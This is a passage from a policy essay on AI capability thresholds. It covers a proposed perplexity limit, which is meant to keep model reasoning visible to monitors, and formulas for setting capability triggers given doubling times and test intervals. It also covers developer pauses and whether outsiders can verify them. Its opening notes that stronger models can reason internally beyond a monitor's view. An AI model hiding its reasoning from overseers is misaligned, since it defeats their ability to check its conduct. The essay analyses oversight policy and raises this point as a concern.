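His numbers show convincingly that loss is a poor measure of overall ability, but they do less to counter OpenAI's stated reason for wanting the limit, which is monitorability. Kaplan accepts that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor can read it. Loss may therefore be a fair guide to how much of a model's reasoning people cannot see.

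Larsen and colleagues, on balance, favor a perplexity limit. They think existing pretraining may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher, in which case the limit would not hold for long. They also worry about an "overhang," in which companies keep discovering better training methods, leave them unused, and then advance suddenly when somebody relaxes the limit. But they prefer a flawed standard that the industry could amend to no standard. They note that Pachocki does not specify who would judge compliance, and they want a reasonable third party to do it.

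### Acting before the date is known

Nobody knows when AI will cross any of these thresholds, and its abilities are not measured continuously. A rule therefore has to allow for AI crossing a threshold between tests.

Suppose ability doubles every *d* months and testers measure it every *g* months. A system can be just below the trigger at one test, and it will have grown by a factor of 2^(*g*/*d*) by the next. To be sure of catching it before it reaches the level of concern, *L*, the trigger has to be no higher than

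trigger = *L* × 2^(−*g*/*d*)

If ability doubles every four months and tests take place every six, the trigger must be set at 2^(−1.5), or about 35 percent, of the level of concern. For example, if the level of concern is a system that can manage 100-hour tasks, the duties should start at 35 hours. This calculation works only for measures that can sensibly double, such as a time horizon, and not for a percentage of questions answered correctly.

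The time needed to put safeguards in place must also be added to *g*. The table shows how low the trigger must be, as a share of the level of concern.

| Months to cover | Doubling every 4 months | Every 3 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (monthly tests) | 84% | 79% | 71% |
| 3 (quarterly tests) | 59% | 50% | 35% |
| 6 (half-yearly tests) | 35% | 25% | 13% |
| 8 (half-yearly tests, two months to respond) | 25% | 16% | 6% |

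Mowshowitz notes in a companion essay on Anthropic's policy that the company plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. With a doubling time of four months, the trigger would be 59 percent of the threshold if reports are three months apart and 35 percent if they are six months apart.

The doubling time is itself a guess. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast over the most recent two years of its data as over the two before. If a regulator set a trigger at 35 percent of the level of concern and the doubling time then fell from four months to two, a system that had narrowly passed one test could be at 2.8 times that level by the next. Even developers can miss such a change. Anthropic has told investors that it recognised some past accelerations only afterwards, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement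 threshold*.

#### Too early or too late

A trigger at 35 percent guarantees that the duties are never late, but they will often be early. How much margin is worth having depends on what each mistake costs. Let a month of acting too early cost *a* and a month of acting too late cost *b*, and let the trigger sit *m* months of growth below the level of concern. Tests come every *g* months, so the system may pass the trigger at any point between two of them. On average the duties are then early by *m*²/(2*g*) months and late by (*g* − *m*)²/(2*g*) months. The total cost is lowest when

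*m* = *g* × *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If triggering too early and triggering too late are equally bad, the best margin is half the gap between tests. With tests every six months and capability doubling every four, the trigger is then 59 percent of the threshold. If triggering late is nine times as bad, the margin is 5.4 months and the trigger is 39 percent. As lateness becomes worse relative to earliness, the margin approaches the full six months and the trigger approaches 35 percent.

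Acting early can set a developer back against its competitors. NDTV Profit reports that in September OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time to improve safety and security, which the company said came at a "real competitive cost". According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic held back a Mythos model from February to June, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks this probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. Many Americans also fear that a slowdown would hand the lead to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 behind if they could not follow American work so closely. It concludes that restricting American companies would use up a good part of the lead, but probably not all of it.

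The harm from delay is harder to estimate and can be much larger. A company can resume training if it finds it was too cautious, but it cannot recall a stolen model or undo an epidemic. The formula treats each late month as equally bad, so it probably understates the case for a wide margin when the harm is irreversible.

A company loses some of its lead if a trigger comes too early, while the public bears most of the damage if it comes too late. A company that chooses its own trigger will therefore tend to set it higher than the public would want, even if it means well.

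More frequent testing eases the trade-off. With monthly tests, a trigger at 84 percent gives the same protection as one at 35 percent with half-yearly tests, so a company can work longer before the duties begin. Drafters can also start with lighter duties, such as tighter security and extra tests, and require a halt in training only at a second trigger closer to the level of concern.

These thresholds assume that outsiders can see the measurements. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He also said that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company would not use that model to make later ones more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety research, which is exempt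 from the 14-day rule.
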